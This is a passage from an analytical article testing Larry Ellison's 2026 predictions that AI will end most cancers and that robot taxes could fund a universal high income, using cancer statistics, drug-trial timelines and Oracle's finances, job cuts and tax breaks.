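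The new record also has independent federal certification, which confirms that the software meets standards for functions, security and data exchange, and that doctors can prescribe controlled drugs with it. Certification does not test whether doctors finish work earlier or patients recover faster. KLAS's satisfaction scores come from customers but mostly describe Millennium, so they are better evidence of how Oracle has treated its customers than of how good the new record is. KLAS called the new record a "pivotal proofpoint" for Oracle. Independent results from a few large hospitals would be far more persuasive than another product launch.

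### The offer to Epic's hospitals

Epic supplies almost twice as many US hospitals as Oracle, so Oracle wants to sell to Epic's hospitals without having to persuade them to give up Epic. In his speech on 27 October, Ellison said a hospital could keep its Epic records system and turn on Oracle's cancer module in the cloud. He said this would involve no data migration. The module would find the cancer staff, the patient's record and the latest test results through connections the hospital already has.

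The technical claim is plausible. Ellison pointed to a pair of standards called SMART on FHIR. FHIR sets a common format for health data, and SMART lets an outside program sign in to a hospital's record system and use that data with permission. US rules require certified record systems, including Epic's, to offer such connections.

But the standard connections are much better suited to reading data than to changing it. A cancer module also has to create chemotherapy orders, adjust doses and stop a treatment when a blood test shows a problem. If Oracle's module held the chemotherapy plan and Epic held the patient's other prescriptions, a change in one that didn't reach the other could hide a dangerous combination of drugs. A hospital would have to test those links carefully, and would probably train its staff too, even though Ellison said they would need no new training.

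The hospital would also have to want a second supplier. Epic already sells a cancer module, Beacon, and is also developing AI tools. TechTarget's *Oracle Health releases AI-powered ambulatory EHR* noted that Epic was due to present its own documentation assistant days after Oracle's August 2025 launch. Beacon is already part of the same system, so Oracle's module would have to be much better to justify paying for both.

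Epic also becomes more useful to nearby hospitals each time another one joins, and a better module would not remove that advantage. Hospitals told KLAS that they chose Epic partly because it made exchanging data with their neighbors easy. Small hospitals can join through a program called Community Connect, which lets them use a larger hospital's Epic system without paying for their own installation.

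Oracle may have more success with products that Epic's customers don't already have, since these can be useful even to a hospital that is happy with Epic. Ellison described an NVIDIA model, built into Oracle's platform, that looks for cancerous lesions in lung scans. He also proposed a tool that would check an insurer's rules before a doctor requests approval for a treatment, so the insurer would never receive a request for a patient who doesn't qualify.

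The most ambitious product is a patient portal that would combine records from hospitals across the United States, whether they use Epic, Cerner or another supplier. Ellison said early adopters would get it in November. Officials could then see anonymous, current figures such as the number of free hospital rooms, which he said would have helped during the COVID pandemic. But a single service holding the whole population's records would be an attractive target for hackers. In October 2025, LifeBridge Health, a hospital group in Baltimore, said a security incident involving Oracle Health had affected some of its patients. To address security, Ellison proposed having users log in by voice, fingerprint and face. This would make stolen passwords less useful but would not protect against a flaw in the servers.

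### Finding patients for trials

The offer to Epic's hospitals matters for Ellison's cancer forecast because too few hospitals use Oracle's records system to form the trials network he described. To join a trial, patients must meet requirements such as a certain type and stage of tumor, previous treatments and healthy kidneys. Today a doctor or research nurse often has to know about the trial and check the requirements by hand. Software can check them against every record it can read and flag likely candidates. A doctor then confirms the match, and the patient decides whether to take part.

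Oracle supplies record systems to 21.9% of US acute care hospitals. If Epic's hospitals were included and the hospitals agreed, the software could search records at about two thirds of US acute care hospitals. Researchers would gain the most in rare cancers, where even a large hospital may see only one or two suitable patients a year. In November 2025, Oracle announced a partnership with the Cancer Center Informatics Society, whose network includes major cancer centers and community hospitals. The partnership's subjects include trials and the exchange of health records (Oracle, 2025).

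Epic also competes with Oracle here. It pools anonymized records from its customers in a research database called Cosmos, and it has little reason to help Oracle become the main intermediary between its customers' patients and drug companies.

The African project is at an early stage. Oracle says the Africa Clinical Research Network began its first trial with the company in February 2026. Trials in more African countries could test drugs on people whom researchers have often left out, the problem Ellison complained about. But many hospitals there still keep records on paper, and would need working digital records before software could search them.

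Distance also limits Ellison's idea, reported by Or-El, of letting patients join trials from anywhere. Software can find a suitable patient in a distant town, but someone there still has to give the drug, do the scans and treat the side effects. A local clinic may be able to do this for a pill with few risks, but for many cancer treatments the patient would still have to travel to a large hospital.

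## What ending most cancers in ten years would take

Ellison set two deadlines, October 2031 and October 2036, but did not define "disappear". A generous reading of "most" is a fall of about half. The table shows what that fall would mean in the United States under each possible meaning of "disappear", using figures from *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026).

| Meaning of "disappear" | Latest US figure | Recent trend | Needed for a fall of half by 2036 |
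| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People stop getting cancer | 2.11 million new cases expected in 2026 | Rate rising 0.2% a year | Rate falling 6.7% a year |
| People stop dying of it | 626,140 deaths expected in 2026 | Rate fell 1.5% from 2022 to 2023 | Rate falling 6.7% a year |
| Treatment cures them | 70% survive at least five years | Up from 63% in the mid-1990s | 85% survive at least five years |

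The number of new cases is a poor measure of progress, because better detection raises it. Prostate cancer cases jumped in the early 1990s when doctors began using a new blood test, and the rate of new cases fell by almost 40% from 2007 to 2014 after official advice turned against screening. If AI finds more tumors early, the number of new cases will probably rise at first.

Deaths are the fairest test of Ellison's prediction. At the latest pace, the US cancer death rate would be only 14% lower by 2036 and would take about 46 years to halve. Melanoma shows how fast a death rate can fall when treatment improves. After new drugs for advanced disease arrived, its death rate fell by nearly 6% a year from 2013 to 2017, then by only 1.2% a year. To halve by Ellison's later date, the death rate for all cancers combined would have to fall slightly faster than melanoma's did in its best four years,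 and keep falling that fast for ten years. Meeting his earlier date would require a fall of 13% a year.

Five-year survival is only a stand-in for cure, since some cancers return later. Patients who have survived five years by October 2031 must have started treatment by October 2026, the month of the speech, so by this measure Ellison could be right by 2031 only if the necessary drugs were already in use.

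### Which cancers, and where

Survival rates differ enormously among the cancers that kill the most people:

| Cancer | Expected US deaths, 2026 | Five-year survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 124,990 | 28% |
| Colon and rectum | 55,230 | 65% |
| Pancreas | 52,740 | 13% |
| Breast (women) | 42,140 | 92% |
| Prostate | 36,320 | 98% |
| Liver | 30,980 | 22% |

If nobody died of the first five, US cancer deaths would fall by slightly less than half, so reaching half would also require ending liver cancer deaths. There has been progress against the worst cancers. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) puts liver cancer survival at 7% in the mid-1990s. Survival from lung cancer that has spread to distant organs rose from 2% to 10%, but nine in ten of those patients still die within five years.

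Ellison also promised that the change would reach everyone. In a 2026 report summarized in *Public health round-up*, the World Health Organization and its cancer agency put the annual toll at 20.6 million new cases and close to 10 million deaths, and warned that new cases could reach nearly 35 million a year by 2050. In rich countries, 87% of women with breast cancer survive five years, compared with about 42% in poor countries. Women in poor countries are dying of a disease that doctors elsewhere can usually treat, so a new drug alone would not save them.

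Trends also differ by age. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* forecasts that the death rate among European Union men aged 25 to 49 will be 17% lower in 2026 than in 2019–2021. It also forecasts a 27% rise in deaths from colorectal cancer among British men of that age over the same period.

### From a target to a patient

A new cancer drug starts with a target, usually a protein that tumor cells need. Chemists design a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Researchers look for a safe dose in phase 1 and for signs that the drug works in phase 2. In phase 3, they compare it with existing treatment in a larger group. If a regulator approves the drug, a company has to make it and hospitals have to give it to the right patients.

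The trial and approval times below are averages across all diseases from BIO, the US biotechnology trade association.

| Step | Typical time | What Oracle sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a target | Varies, often years | Computing, anonymized patient records |
| Design and laboratory tests | About 5 years | Computing |
| Human trials | 9.2 years | Patient matching, trial data tools |
| Approval | 1.3 years | Data tools for safety monitoring |
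| Manufacture | Weeks for a personal vaccine | General business software |
| Delivery | Years to reach most patients | Hospital records, including a cancer module |

So Oracle has something to sell at every step, but its products mostly help other people do the work. In a January press release, Oracle (2026) offered drug companies an AI platform that combines their own data with millions of anonymized health records. The records could show, for example, which patients stop responding to a drug, but not what an untested drug will do.

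AI has shortened design the most. Insilico Medicine used it to find a target for a lung-scarring disease and choose a molecule in about 18 months. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but only 18 patients received that dose, and the disease isn't cancer. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021 and published the trial in mid-2025, so testing had already taken much longer than design.

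Relay Therapeutics used computer simulations of a protein's movements to design a breast cancer drug, which entered phase 3 trials in 2025. Drugs at that stage have a reasonable chance of reaching patients before 2031, unlike most drugs that haven't been designed yet.

Failure is a bigger problem than delay. BIO found that from 2011 to 2020 about 49% of cancer drugs passed phase 1, 25% of those passed phase 2, 48% of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 92% of the rest, for an overall success rate of 5.3%. Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted AI-discovered drugs in 2024, found that 80% to 90% passed phase 1 but only about 40% passed phase 2, though the phase 2 figure is based on just ten drugs. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. It is less clear that it picks better targets, which phase 2 mostly tests. Even if AI doubled the phase 2 rate for cancer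 drugs, nearly nine in ten would still fail.

Detection has moved faster. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. But in February 2026 the company GRAIL announced that its blood test for many cancers had not significantly reduced the number of cancers found at a late stage, which was the main goal of its trial of 142,000 people in England.

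Software for reading scans, like the lung model Ellison described, can help only people who get scanned. Siegel and colleagues report that in 2022, only 18% of eligible Americans had had a lung cancer scan in the past year. Screening lowers the odds of dying of lung cancer by 16% to 24% among people at high risk, so persuading more of them to get scanned might save more lives than a better model would.

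Surgeons still control most of what surgical robots do in hospitals. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot perform a key part of gallbladder removal by itself, and it succeeded on all eight organs tested, which came from dead pigs. A robot that cut out only cancer cells, as Ellison imagines, would help patients whose tumor is still in one place, but it could do much less for those whose cancer has spread, who account for many cancer deaths.

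### A treatment designed today

Suppose a company finishes designing a drug in December 2026 and needs another year for laboratory and animal tests. With BIO's average times, and assuming the drug never fails, the rest goes as follows:

| Stage | Length | Finished by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Spring 2030 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Late 2033 |
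| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Early 2037 |
| Approval | 1.3 years | Mid-2038 |

At this pace, the drug misses both of Ellison's dates. But cancer drugs that work very well can move much faster, because US regulators sometimes approve them on early evidence that tumors shrink. They approved osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, in 2015, about two years and eight months after the first patient took it. If the new drug needed only six months of laboratory tests and then matched osimertinib's pace, doctors could prescribe it in early 2030. The first patients prescribed it would reach five-year survival in early 2035.

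That makes Ellison's prediction more plausible than the averages suggest, at least for 2036. But osimertinib treats only certain kinds of lung cancer. To end most cancer deaths, dozens of drugs would have to be developed that quickly, with nearly all the programs starting in the next few years.

### Would wider access to trials help?

Ellison proposes letting far more patients join trials. Only about 7% of US cancer patients join a treatment trial, so enrollment could grow a lot. *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients* (Stan, 2026) describes recruitment as one of the slowest parts of developing a drug.

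A trial that needs 600 patients and recruits 20 a month takes 30 months to enroll them. If it then follows the last patient for two years and takes six months to analyze, it lasts five years in total. If better matching doubled the recruitment rate, the trial would last three years and nine months. Even if recruitment were ten times faster, it would last two years and nine months, because follow-up and analysis would still take two and a half years.

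This example is slightly unfair to Ellison, because many cancer trials end after a set number of deaths or relapses, and a trial with more patients reaches that number sooner. But the better a drug works, the longer this takes, because fewer patients die or relapse. Doctors also have to wait to find out whether a benefit lasts and whether side effects appear late.

If recruitment takes up half of the 9.2 years of trials and Oracle's software halves that time, the average drug in the timeline above would win approval in early 2036 instead of mid-2038. That would be a major achievement for a software company, but it would leave only about half a year to treat everyone before Ellison's later deadline.

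Oracle is some way from that. A week before the speech, it announced an agreement with the drug company AstraZeneca to use hospital data and AI to find patients for clinical trials. Stan reports that the agreement is non-binding and that the first project, in Abu Dhabi, concerns high blood pressure. Cancer comes later, along with heart, kidney, lung and rare diseases. AstraZeneca will not see patients' identities, and each project must pass legal, privacy and ethics checks.

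Cost can keep patients out of a clinical trial even after software has identified them as candidates. In *He Hears Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Could Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's*, Terzo (2026) warns older Americans that Medicare may cover a trial without paying for the experimental drug.

### The 48-hour vaccine

Ellison made a more specific cancer prediction on 21 January 2025, beside President Trump at the White House launch of the Stargate data center program. He described a blood test that would use AI to find cancer early. Doctors would then sequence the tumor's genes and design a vaccine for that one patient. Robots would make the vaccine in about 48 hours.

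The vaccine would use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A tumor's mutations produce abnormal proteins. The patient's cells use the mRNA to make pieces of these proteins, so that the immune system learns to attack cells that carry them. Software predicts which mutations are most likely to trigger an immune response.

Personalized cancer vaccines have the best trial results of anything Ellison has promoted. Moderna and Merck tested such a vaccine in 157 patients whose high-risk melanoma had been surgically removed. After about five years, patients who received the vaccine with an existing immune drug had a 49% lower risk of relapse or death than those who received the drug alone. A phase 3 trial that began in 2023, with about 1,100 patients, is a much stronger test.

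But the melanoma trial began in 2019, and the companies announced the five-year results in January 2026. Each vaccine took several weeks to make. If robots had made them in 48 hours, patients would have started treatment a little sooner, but doctors would still have had to follow them for five years. The vaccines also don't work in everyone. In an early trial of a similar vaccine for pancreatic cancer, only eight of 16 patients had a measurable immune response.

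Some of Ellison's money has gone into related work. The Ellison Institute of Technology, his research institute in Oxford, announced in September 2025 that Lennard Lee, chief medical officer of its clinic, had won time on Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer for cancer vaccine research. The institute's much larger vaccine grant, £118 million to the University of Oxford, is for infectious diseases, according to Cherwell's *Larry Ellison Institute gives Oxford £118 million for AI vaccine research*. The US government canceled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025. Those projects were for respiratory infections, but the decision probably discouraged companies from investing in the technology.

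### Ellison's research institutes

Ellison's current research institutes grew out of a cancer project. In 2016 he gave the University of Southern California $200 million for a cancer center under the oncologist David Agus. The center later separated from the university. The Independent traces the Oxford institute to this Los Angeles project and says its mission has since expanded to include food, clean energy and government policy.

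Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* (2025) describes plans to expand the campus from 300,000 to 2 million square feet, with room for up to 7,000 staff. Ellison was expected to invest £10 billion over a decade. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reports that he had committed only £2 billion and had cut the number of projects from between 10 and 20 to a handful, centered on AI and robotics, DNA sequencing, generative biology (designing new biological molecules and organisms) and plant science. The institute's first president, John Bell, left in September 2025 after clashing with Ellison over what Bell saw as a "downgraded vision".

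The institute also handed the Africa Clinical Research Network to an outside organization. This appears to be the African trial network that Ellison praised in his speech, so Oracle remains involved in a project that his institute no longer runs.

The cancer work is now mostly in Los Angeles, at the Ellison Medical Institute. According to Ellison Institute of Technology's *EIT Names Board of Directors* (2026), Bell's successor, Santa Ono, left Oxford in August 2026 to concentrate on cancer research in Los Angeles. On 4 November, eight days after Ellison's speech, the Los Angeles institute gave official notice that it would permanently cut 88 jobs in January 2027. *Larry Ellison's Cancer Research Institute Lays Off 88 Employees in Los Angeles* (Diniar, 2026) says the institute's LinkedIn profile lists 51 to 200 employees. If that is accurate, the institute is losing at least 44% of its staff.

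The institute has not explained the cuts. Ellison may be moving the money to other cancer research, or he may think that research using AI needs fewer laboratory staff. Still, shrinking a cancer institute now is odd if its founder believes the decisive five years have just begun.

### The best case, and the reply

Some people who know more biology than Ellison share his optimism. Terzo's headline cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who trained as a biophysicist. Amodei argued in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect the benefit. A trial of a much better drug would show its benefit quickly, as happened with osimertinib.

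If Amodei is right, the arithmetic supports Ellison's prediction. Fifty years of decline at 1.5% a year would cut the US cancer death rate by 53%, and a hundred years would cut it by 78%. But that progress would also have to reach patients within the ten years. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, said in 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, had hoped to start its first human trials by the end of 2025 but later moved the date to the end of 2026.

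Oncologists' main objection is that cancers evolve. A tumor may contain a billion cells. If one in a million resists a drug, the drug kills almost all of the tumor but leaves a thousand cells to regrow. A second drug with a different target could kill those too, but some mutations protect against both, and two drugs together are often more toxic. Osimertinib was developed to overcome resistance to earlier drugs, and most advanced tumors eventually resist it too. AI may help doctors choose better combinations, but they will still have to try them in patients and wait to see whether the cancer comes back.

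Cancer researchers also tend to describe success differently from Ellison. Rebecca Siegel of the American Cancer Society calls the rise in survival a "stunning victory" that has turned many cancers into chronic diseases. William Dahut, an oncologist and the society's chief scientific officer, stresses the physical, emotional and financial problems of the growing number of survivors. In the future they describe, far fewer people die of cancer, but many more live with it and hospitals care for more cancer patients.

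That future is considerably more likely by 2036 than one in which most cancers have disappeared. The US death rate could conceivably halve by then if AI very soon improves the choice of targets as much as it has improved the design of molecules. Meeting the 2031 date is close to impossible, because the treatments that could do so are already in trials and few look like cures. Worldwide, even 2036 looks out of reach. *Engineering Functional Biomaterials for Targeted and Localized Cancer Drug Delivery*, a review article, puts Africa's toll in 2022 at about 755,000 deaths and 1.15 million new cases. That is roughly two deaths for every three cases, more than twice the US ratio, and much of the gap comes from a lack of access to existing screening, surgery and drugs.

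## Whether robots could fund a universal high income

Ellison expects cheap robot labor to lower prices, and a tax on the robots' output to replace taxes on wages and pay everyone a high income. For this to work, the tax would have to raise enough to cover those payments. In Or-El's account, Ellison gave no figure for the income or the tax rate, and his only worked example was a house.

### How much of a house is labor?

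Ellison supposed that labor makes up 80% of the cost of a house. The US National Association of Home Builders regularly asks its members where the money goes. Its *Cost of Constructing a Home* survey for 2024 divides the price of an average new house as follows:

| Part of the price | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Construction (labor and materials) | 64.4% |
| Land, ready to build on | 13.7% |
| Overhead, financing, marketing and sales commission | 10.8% |
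| Builder's profit | 11.0% |

The survey does not separate labor from materials, but a common rule of thumb is that labor makes up 30% to 50% of construction costs. If labor is 40%, robots that did all the on-site work for free would lower the price of the house by about 26%.

Even if robots did all the work from the sawmill to the sales office, the saving would fall well short of 80%. Ellison could reply that materials contain labor too, such as cutting timber and firing bricks. Workers receive a little over half of US income, so suppose labor makes up 55% of the cost of materials. Adding that labor and the entire overhead and sales row brings the total saving to about 58%.

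Land is a bigger problem than the survey suggests, because new houses tend to be built where land is cheap. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) attributes about 80% of the rise in real house prices across 14 rich countries since the Second World War to rising land prices. Robots can't make more land where people want to live. If construction became cheap and everyone had a high income, buyers would have more money to bid for the same plots.

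### Cheap goods or tax revenue

Suppose Ellison's 80% is right anyway, and the robots cost nothing. A house that used to cost 100 to build now costs 20. The state can tax some of the saving of 80, and the rest can lower the price. A tax that takes half of the saving raises 40 and leaves the price at 60. The price can fall to 20 only if the state taxes none of the saving.

The state also loses the taxes that the builders used to pay. If they paid a quarter of their 80 in wages as tax, the first 20 of robot tax only replaces that lost revenue.

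| Share of the saving taxed | Price of the house | Robot tax raised | Left after replacing the lost wage taxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| A quarter | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Half | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Three quarters | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The table's prices depend on competition passing the untaxed saving on to buyers. If the robots' owners keep some of it as profit, the house costs more, though the state could tax the profit. If the robots cost a quarter as much as the builders did, taxing half of the smaller saving leaves the price at 70 and the state with 10 after it replaces the lost wage taxes. If the robots are free but labor is a more realistic 26% of the original price, the same tax rate leaves the price at 87 and the state with 6.5.

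In the middle row, the buyer saves 40 and the state collects 40, which together equal the 80 that the builders no longer earn. If the country builds the same number of houses as before, it gains the builders' free time but no extra goods. The robots have mostly moved money from builders to buyers and taxpayers. People become richer on average only if the robots, or the people they replace, produce something extra.

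### How much growth would it take?

Growth eases the conflict. If the country builds twice as many houses at a price of 60, the tax raises 80 for every house the country used to build, and buyers still get their discount.

Paying about 270 million US adults $60,000 a year each, close to what a typical full-time US worker earns, would cost $16 trillion, or just over half of US output of roughly $31 trillion. If the government could spend a quarter of output on the payment, on top of its current spending, each adult would get about $29,000 a year. Total taxes would then be about half of output, a higher share than in Denmark or France.

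To reach $60,000 at that tax rate, the economy would have to be 2.1 times as large. That would take about 37 years at 2% growth, a little below the recent US average. Reaching that size in ten years would take growth of 7.6% a year. Falling prices wouldn't add to these gains, because growth after inflation already includes them.

Economists disagree widely about whether AI could fund a universal high income. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. It assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks in that time, which now looks low. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) found it plausible, though far from certain, that AI able to do nearly all human work would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. In that case, the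 income Ellison predicts would be affordable within a few years. It would be much harder to afford if AI transforms office work while construction and care still need people.

### The case for and against taxing robots

Economists have a standard argument against taxing robots. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with a good enough set of other taxes should not interfere with firms' choice of tools, because doing so would make the country produce less from the same resources. In 2017, after Bill Gates proposed a robot tax, former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers asked why the government should single out robots when word processors and airport kiosks had also replaced workers, and warned that production could move abroad.

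The main counterargument is that governments can't compensate every worker who loses out. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap and can't easily switch. A robot tax supports their wages by slowing automation. In the model, the best tax falls to zero once those workers have retired. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's price.

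Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo come closest to supporting Ellison. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), they estimate an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100, including $30 in tax, and a machine costs $80, including $4 in tax. The firm buys the machine because it is cheaper after tax, even though it uses $76 worth of resources and the worker would use $70. Shifting taxes from labor to capital would prevent such mistakes, and Ellison proposes a shift in that direction.

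But a tax of the size recommended in these studies would raise very little. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 34,000 industrial robots installed in the United States in 2024. At $100,000 each, a 3.7% tax would have raised about $126 million, or 47 cents per adult. To fund a universal high income, Ellison would need a tax on a large part of the economy's output rather than a small charge that slows automation.

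Korinek and Lockwood discuss that larger problem in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They propose that governments rely more on consumption taxes as wages shrink, and later tax AI systems directly if those systems themselves use a growing share of output. An advantage of a consumption tax is that governments wouldn't have to count robots. But it would raise the price of what robots make, so buyers would lose part of the savings from automation.

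### What counts as a robot?

A robot tax that covered only physical machines would apply to a machine that lays bricks but not to a program that does the work of ten payroll clerks, so Oracle's AI agents would be exempt. Extending the tax to all software that saves labor would make it apply to spreadsheets too.

Ellison avoids some of this by proposing to tax the value robots produce instead of the robots themselves. But someone would have to measure that value. When a robot removes a tumor while an anesthetist keeps the patient asleep and a surgeon supervises, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the hospital's fee to attribute to the robot.

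A tax on cash flow would avoid the problem. If a firm has sales of 100 and spends 30 on materials, 20 on wages and 10 on machines, it pays tax on the remaining 40, whatever tools it used. This is similar to a corporate income tax that lets firms deduct investment immediately. But competition may force firms to pass most of the savings from automation on to customers, leaving little profit to tax.

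Another difficulty is deciding which government should receive the tax. A French hospital could use a model that a Californian company runs on chips in Texas, and all three governments might claim the revenue. The closest thing to a robot tax so far came in 2017, when South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called it the world's first robot tax.

### Oracle's job cuts

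Early studies found only limited effects of AI on employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers and found no significant effect on their pay or hours. Both studies used data from before the latest AI agents, so they are a weak guide to the next ten years.

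Oracle is one of the few large companies to tell regulators that AI has reduced its workforce. It had about 141,000 full-time employees at the end of May 2026, down 13% from 162,000 a year earlier. In its annual report, Oracle attributes some of the reductions to AI but doesn't say how many. It also lists acquisitions, poor performance, and changes in management, products and strategy as reasons for restructuring. The headline *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026) therefore gives AI too much of the blame. *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (Moon, 2026) more accurately describes AI as one of the reasons.

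The pattern of the cuts also points to other causes. Stan cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that Oracle Health lost 8,000 to 10,000 people. That business has been losing hospitals to Epic for years, which is an ordinary reason to cut staff. The clearest case of replacement in Stan's article is a team of 47 database administrators in Austin whose work AI agents reportedly took over. They were about 0.2% of the total cuts.

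Oracle cut more jobs in September 2026. Millward (2026), in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had lost jobs in many parts of the company, including cloud infrastructure, which the earlier cuts had largely spared. Oracle did not disclose how many people it dismissed and kept hiring for AI and data-center jobs, according to *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026).

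Savings from the layoffs can't pay for much of Oracle's construction. If each of the 21,000 employees cost $150,000 a year, Oracle saves about $3.2 billion annually, enough for three weeks of capital expenditure at the fiscal 2026 rate. Severance and other restructuring costs came to $1.8 billion, up from $374 million the year before, according to TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce*.

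Oracle's leaders have become more willing to talk about replacing human work. In remarks that appear to come from his 2025 keynote, Ellison said "I don't think that's true" of the idea that AI would replace people, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Training AI Models Is a Bigger Prize Than Building Them*. A year later he described robots doing so much work that governments could fund themselves by taxing it. At the 2026 conference, co-chief executive Mike Sicilia questioned whether all of today's work would be necessary, according to *Oracle co-CEO Mike Sicilia questions whether all of today's work will be 'necessary'* (Hale, 2026).

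### Who taxes the machines now?

Several governments that host Oracle's campuses tax the machines less than other property. In New Mexico, Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter in 2025. The county formally owns the property under this arrangement, so the project is exempt from property tax for 30 years. The developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over those years, or $12 million a year. A 1% property tax on a tenth of the project's stated value would raise $165 million a year.

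Local authorities in Texas agreed to waive 85% of the Abilene campus's property tax for its first years. Michigan exempts large data centers from its 6% sales and use tax if they invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs. That exemption saves $600 million on $10 billion of chips and other equipment. Developers receive some of these breaks, but Oracle probably gets much of the benefit, because it pays the rent and usually buys the chips.

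Local officials can reasonably argue that a campus paying a small fraction of the normal tax may still bring in more than empty land, and that without the tax break the developer might build somewhere else. But Ellison's robot tax would face the same competition between places. A single county or state could hardly impose it, and even a national tax would encourage companies to put their machines abroad.

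Oracle paid $3.7 billion in income taxes in fiscal 2026, about 19% of its pre-tax profit of $19.6 billion. Its reported effective tax rate was lower, at 12.6%, compared with the US federal rate of 21%. Most of the gap came from share-based pay. When employees receive shares that have risen since Oracle granted them, the company can deduct the higher value, which cut its rate by 10.6 percentage points. Higher taxes elsewhere canceled out nearly all of the savings from lower taxes in Switzerland, Malta and Bermuda.

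Oracle's low tax rate may not last. The shares it granted in fiscal 2026 were worth $243 on average when granted, more than twice the $116 at which it sold stock in November. If the price stays at that level, those grants will raise Oracle's tax rate as employees receive the shares.

Oracle's tax bill also shows the gap that a robot tax would have to fill. If software replaces a US employee who earns $150,000, and that person doesn't find another job, the government loses perhaps $45,000 a year in taxes on the wages. If Oracle keeps the $150,000 as extra profit, it pays $31,500 in federal corporate tax on it.

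Oracle does not appear to have taken a public position on robot taxes. Its annual report says it seeks state and local tax incentives, and it lists the loss of those incentives and new taxes on digital businesses among its risks. Such warnings are normal, but they show that Oracle treats higher taxes on technology as a threat to its business, even though Ellison presented them as the way to make everyone rich.

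### What Oracle's sales depend on

Oracle needs companies to pay for automation. Its AI agents and the computing it rents to OpenAI are valuable only if customers expect them to save labor or increase output. Governments can be good customers too. Watters, the Oracle applications executive, told Or-El that governments and banks are now the most advanced users of AI.

Oracle does not need governments to share out the gains, and a robot tax could cost it money. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on work that software could do just as well. It would pay up to $10 million a year for the software, but no more than $5 million if the state took half the value of the software's output. The income payments might help Oracle indirectly, since its customers would suffer if millions of people lost their wages and stopped spending. But the whole economy would share that benefit, while the tax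 would fall directly on what Oracle sells.

Oracle also needs much less automation than Ellison predicts. OpenAI would need about $120 billion in annual revenue to pay for its Oracle contract with half of it. If all that revenue came from replacing workers who cost $100,000 a year each, and customers paid OpenAI half of what they saved, AI would replace 2.4 million workers. That is about 1.5% of US employment, and many of the customers are abroad. In practice, much of the money would come from people who use AI to do more in the jobs they already have. Oracle's contracts could therefore pay off even if nearly everyone still works for a living and nobody receives a universal high income.

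## How far Ellison's stakes should change what a listener believes

Most of Ellison's fortune is in Oracle shares, so it depends more on investors' enthusiasm for AI than on whether his predictions come true.

### His shares and his loans

CapEdge's *Oracle Corporation*, a list of insiders' holdings from 2025 filings, shows Ellison with 1.158 billion shares, or 40.3% of the company. By September 2026 he owned a little over 38%, according to Reuters' *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026). He does not seem to have sold any shares, and most of the drop came from the roughly 140 million new shares Oracle issued over the summer to pay for construction.

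Each $1 change in the share price makes Ellison about $1.16 billion richer or poorer on paper.

| Date | Share price | Value of Ellison's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, when Oracle granted him options | $280 | $324 billion |
| End of May 2026 | about $226 | $262 billion |
| 11 September 2026 | about $150 | $174 billion |
| 27 October 2026, the day of the speech | about $132 | $152 billion |
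| 20 November 2026 | about $102 | $118 billion |

Ellison was briefly richer than Elon Musk in September 2025 (Puri, 2026, *Larry Ellison's AI Bet Made Him Richer Than Musk*). Forbes magazine estimated his wealth at $296.6 billion on 2 June 2026 and $137.7 billion on 22 November (Kommersant, 2026, *Forbes*). He had dropped from second-richest person in the world to twelfth, behind three heirs to the Walmart fortune (Burleigh, 2026, *Oracle’s Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires*).

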